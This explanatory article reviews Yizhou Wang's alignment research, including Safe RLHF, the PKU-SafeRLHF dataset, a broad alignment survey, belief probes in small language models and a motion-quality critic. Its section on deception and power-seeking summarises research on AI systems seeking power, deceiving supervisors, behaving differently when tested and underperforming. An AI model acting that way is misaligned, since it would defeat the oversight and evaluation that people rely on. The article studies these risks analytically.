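Safe RLHF has become a standard baseline that later researchers try to beat. They also reuse its data and models. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained with the team's data and took their reward and cost scores from models the team had released. The code has a modest following outside academic papers. It had about 1,600 stars on the GitHub page of the Peking University team, PKU-Alignment, in July 2026, up from 1,137 in April 2024.

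Some of the students applied their experience in industry. Liu worked at the Chinese company Baichuan, and he, Ji, Dai, Pan and Sun all co-authored the paper on its Baichuan 2 language models. Their authorship does not establish that Baichuan used Safe RLHF.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's successor to BeaverTails, a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. At least 28 annotators worked on it with AI, which the researchers credit with making the labels more consistent.

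In Ji and colleagues' tests on three generations of Alpaca, models trained on the new data improved more than models trained on BeaverTails. In the second generation, the model trained on the new data beat the original on harmlessness 94.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on BeaverTails. Even a single overall ranking from the new dataset gave better results than separate rankings from BeaverTails, on both helpfulness and harmlessness, in all three generations. Separate rankings still helped within the new dataset, but less than changing datasets did, so data quality seems to have mattered more than the separation that BeaverTails introduced.

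Yang is the corresponding author of PKU-SafeRLHF. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 has 13 authors, and Yizhou Wang, Pan and Liu are not among them. The Wang in the author list is Kaile Wang, a different researcher.

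## The AI alignment survey, research since 2023 and recorded views

Wang's third alignment work of 2023 was a survey of the whole field, published in October, the same month as the Safe RLHF paper. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) covers research from training methods such as RLHF to international governance. The team announced the survey on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, and asked readers to point out missing references. They hoped it would give AI researchers new to the field a place to start.

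The first four authors contributed equally, and Yang is the only corresponding author. In 2026 the journal ACM Computing Surveys published a 38-page version. dblp lists it with the subtitle "A Contemporary Survey" instead of "A Comprehensive Survey", and with Jiayi Zhou as fourth author instead of ninth. Wang is 25th of the 29 authors, just before Song-Chun Zhu. His place near the end of the list may reflect an advisory role, but the survey is much weaker evidence of his involvement than his corresponding authorship of BeaverTails.

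### Four aims and a cycle

Ji and colleagues acknowledged that researchers have no agreed definition of alignment. "Human" might mean one user or all of humanity, and an intention might be an explicit order, the wish behind it, or a preference that shows only in someone's behaviour. They described an aligned system through four aims, which they abbreviated to RICE:

- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
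- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches decisions, and it does not hide its reasoning.
- Controllability: people can direct it, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality: it respects society's norms and values.

These aims are broader than "helpful, honest and harmless", a common standard for chatbots, because they include human control and resistance to attack. Ethicality is the hardest to specify. Ji and colleagues defined it partly as following "global moral standards", but accepted that universally consistent human values may not exist. They pointed to values that recur across cultures, such as ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified through surveys in 20 countries. They cautioned that such findings may not hold in other times and places.

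They then divided alignment work into two phases. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment checks the trained system and governs its use. Developers use what they learn from the checks to revise the requirements for the next round of training. The checks and rules of backward alignment can apply at every stage, including during training.

Forward alignment starts with learning from feedback, which includes BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. A major unsolved problem here is scalable oversight, or how people can judge the work of systems more capable than they are. Forward alignment also has to deal with distribution shift, where a system faces situations unlike those in its training. Suppose an assistant has learned to win people's approval instead of doing what they want. During training the two goals lead to the same behaviour, because people approve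 of answers that do what they want, but the behaviour differs when a user cannot check the answer.

Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system through safety tests, deliberate attacks and studies of its inner workings. Governance covers the rules that governments and companies set, and outside audits. The categories overlap in practice. Safe RLHF, for instance, used trick questions both to test the model and to train it.

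The part of the survey closest to Wang's camera research concerns groups of AI systems, which can do harm together even when each behaves sensibly. Ji and colleagues gave the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between automated traders helped to briefly wipe out trillions of dollars in market value. This problem did not fully arise for most of the lab's cooperative cameras. The sensors in ToM2C all shared one reward, whereas traders, companies and countries have conflicting interests.

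### Deception and power-seeking

AI systems might seek power because money, access and influence help with almost any goal. A system told only to maximise investment returns, for example, might manipulate the market unless something in its training or design prevents it. Ji and colleagues cited a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, in a standard mathematical model of decision-making and under certain assumptions, the best strategies tend to involve seeking power. However, the proof concerns only the best possible strategies, which trained systems rarely find.

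They also cited experiments in which Ethan Perez and colleagues asked language models questions designed to bring out such tendencies. The models often suggested power-seeking behaviour, and RLHF made this more common. This finding is more directly relevant to the team's own methods, although a model's answers to test questions may not predict what it would do with real resources.

In deceptive alignment, a system misleads its supervisors while appearing to do what they want. The survey's clearest example comes from simulated evolution, where digital organisms evolved to detect when researchers were testing them and to reproduce more slowly during the tests. Selection alone can produce this behaviour, so the organisms did not need to understand what they were doing. Ji and colleagues also counted as deceptive alignment cases where a language model gives a worse answer than it could. This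 seems too broad, since a model can fall short of its ability without misleading anyone on purpose.

Deception would be a particular problem for RLHF, which depends on people's ability to judge a model's output. The BeaverTails annotators saw only questions and written answers, so they could not have distinguished a harmless model from one that had learned to appear harmless while being judged.

Ji and colleagues described some of the factors that might lead to these behaviours as speculative. They also noted that some of the same abilities are useful. For example, a system that knows more about its own situation may understand a request better, but it may also exploit its reward or deceive people more easily.

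### Finding beliefs inside a language model

In 2024, Wang's group studied a related question, whether a language model represents what different people believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, presented this as useful for alignment and cited the survey. In the survey's terms, the work is interpretability research, and it does not train a model to follow anyone's values. Wentao Zhu is the first author, and he and Wang are the corresponding authors.

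The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." If Noor missed the swap, the statement is false but she believes it.

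As the model read the last word, they recorded the output of each of its attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head:

*P*(statement true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the head's output as a list of numbers, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ turns a score into a probability, as in the reward model. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether Noor would think it true. Many heads' outputs contained enough information for the first task. On the second, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

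Wentao Zhu and colleagues interpreted the first result as the model's representation of its own beliefs. That interpretation is generous, because the probes predict what is true in the story, and a model could represent this without having any view of itself. The second result supports the paper's title better, at least the part about "others".

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also tried changing it. While the model answered a question, they shifted the outputs of selected heads:

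*x*(new) = *x* + ασθ

In this formula θ is the direction in which the probe becomes more confident that the character believes something false, σ is now the usual spread of outputs along that direction, and α sets the size of the push. They tested Mistral and another small model, DeepSeek-7B, on what a character would believe:

| Model | Direction of push | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Correct on both versions |
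|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | False belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | False belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral improved substantially. DeepSeek improved on stories where the character missed the change but got worse on the others, and the share of stories it got right in both versions barely changed. The intervention seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer as if people are mistaken. The experiment shows that these directions affect both models' answers, but only Mistral clearly became better at this kind of reasoning.

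The directions also had some effect on other tasks. When the researchers reused them on questions about what a character would do next, Mistral's score on both versions rose from 26% to 33% and DeepSeek's from 31% to 37%. On questions that required working back from an action to a belief, Mistral's score rose from 16% to 22%, but DeepSeek's fell from 29% to 28%. Both models were weak even with the intervention, whereas GPT-4 answered both versions of the basic belief question correctly 97% of the time without it.

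### Learning what looks natural

In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), alignment means matching people's sense of how a body should move. Programs that generate human movement for games or virtual reality often produce jittery limbs or feet that slide along the floor. The researchers wanted a score for these faults that agreed with human judgement, because existing measures mostly compared a clip with a recorded one or checked a few rules. A rule about feet, for example, cannot detect an arm that twists the wrong way.

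Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions, each showing four clips of the same action. They chose the most natural clip or, in only 2.29% of cases, marked all four as good or bad. On a sample of 312 questions, all ten agreed 82.37% of the time, and any two agreed about 90% of the time. The BeaverTails annotators agreed much less often when they ranked answers. Good movement is probably easier to recognise than a good answer, but the annotators also had a list of specific faults to reject. An expert also checked a tenth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo any batch in which they matched the expert less than 90% of the time.

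Each usable question gave three pairs, each with the chosen clip preferred to one of the others. The researchers used these pairs to train MotionCritic, a model that learns to score clips the way an RLHF reward model learns to score answers. MotionCritic agreed with people's choices on 85.07% of test pairs, compared with 71.78% for the best existing measure, which checks contact with the ground. It still reached 81.43% on clips from a different generator, judged by a new annotator.

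They then used the critic to improve a motion generator. Ordinary RLHF uses reinforcement learning for this step, but here they could adjust the generator's parameters directly by calculating how small changes in a clip would affect its score. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the generator from changing too much at once. New evaluators preferred the results as training went on. This fine-tuning took 800 steps, compared with 350,000 for the original training.

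At 600 steps, the critic's average score for the clips had risen from −1.64 to 2.78, and the clips still matched the requested action 98% of the time. By 800 steps, the match rate had fallen to 88%, although evaluators still liked how the clips looked. Training towards one kind of human judgement had apparently begun to damage something the critic did not measure, a common problem with learned rewards. The researchers recommended using the critic for either training or evaluation, but not both at once.

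### Working out what one person wants

In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used "desire alignment" to mean a household robot's ability to work out what an unfamiliar user wants. They later retitled the paper *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation*. The paper's co-authors included Zhong, Yang and Yizhou Wang, and its first author, Yuanfei Wang, had also led ToM2C. The corresponding authors were Yuanpei Chen and Hao Dong, so this was less clearly Yizhou Wang's project than the paper on beliefs.

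The researchers built a simulated home called HA-Desire, in which a language model plays the user of a robot. The simulated user has underlying values and chooses goals that fit them, but its requests to the robot can be vague. For example, a user who asks for a snack may care mostly about eating healthily. The robot has to infer such desires from the conversation, and its software, FAMER, then rules out actions unrelated to them. The researchers reported that this improved both the robot's performance and the efficiency of its communication.

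This is closer to everyday theory of mind than ToM2C was, but the user is still a language model, which may express wishes more consistently than a tired or distracted person would. Success in the simulation therefore does not show that the robot would understand real people.

Desire alignment also leaves out harm, which is central to BeaverTails. A user may want something that would hurt someone else, so a robot that correctly infers a desire still has to decide whether to act on it.

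### Other recent work

Wang still publishes mostly in other fields. The CSAuthors bibliography lists papers from 2025 on brain scans, 3D models of the body and methods for discovering cause and effect, though it may include papers by other people with the same name. One paper on medical imaging, *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, has the word "alignment" in its title. Others, on empathetic robots and agents that play the board game Diplomacy, continue the lab's interest in social behaviour.

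Wang also resumed regular work with Song-Chun Zhu. The dblp database lists several joint papers from 2024, including one on adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners and another on visual reasoning. Peking University also lists *The Tong Test*, published that year in the journal *Engineering*, with Yujia Peng as first author and Zhu as last. It proposes evaluating artificial general intelligence through physical and social interactions, which is consistent with Zhu's long-standing criticism of AI that relies on large amounts of data.

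### Wang's recorded views

Wang's personal views on AI risk are much harder to establish than his research. A large group wrote the survey's passages on deception, power-seeking and governance, so they are not evidence of what he in particular thinks. The paper on beliefs had only three authors, and its impact statement called for responsible development and warned against treating the results as evidence of consciousness. But the three made that statement jointly, and the conference required one.

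Peking University's profile of Wang lists his research interests as computational vision, cognitive computing, medical image analysis and computational arts. It also lists BeaverTails and Safe RLHF among his publications, so the university updated at least part of the profile after he began working on alignment, though the description of his interests may be older. Neither the profile nor these papers contains a statement by Wang alone on AI risk, safety or governance.
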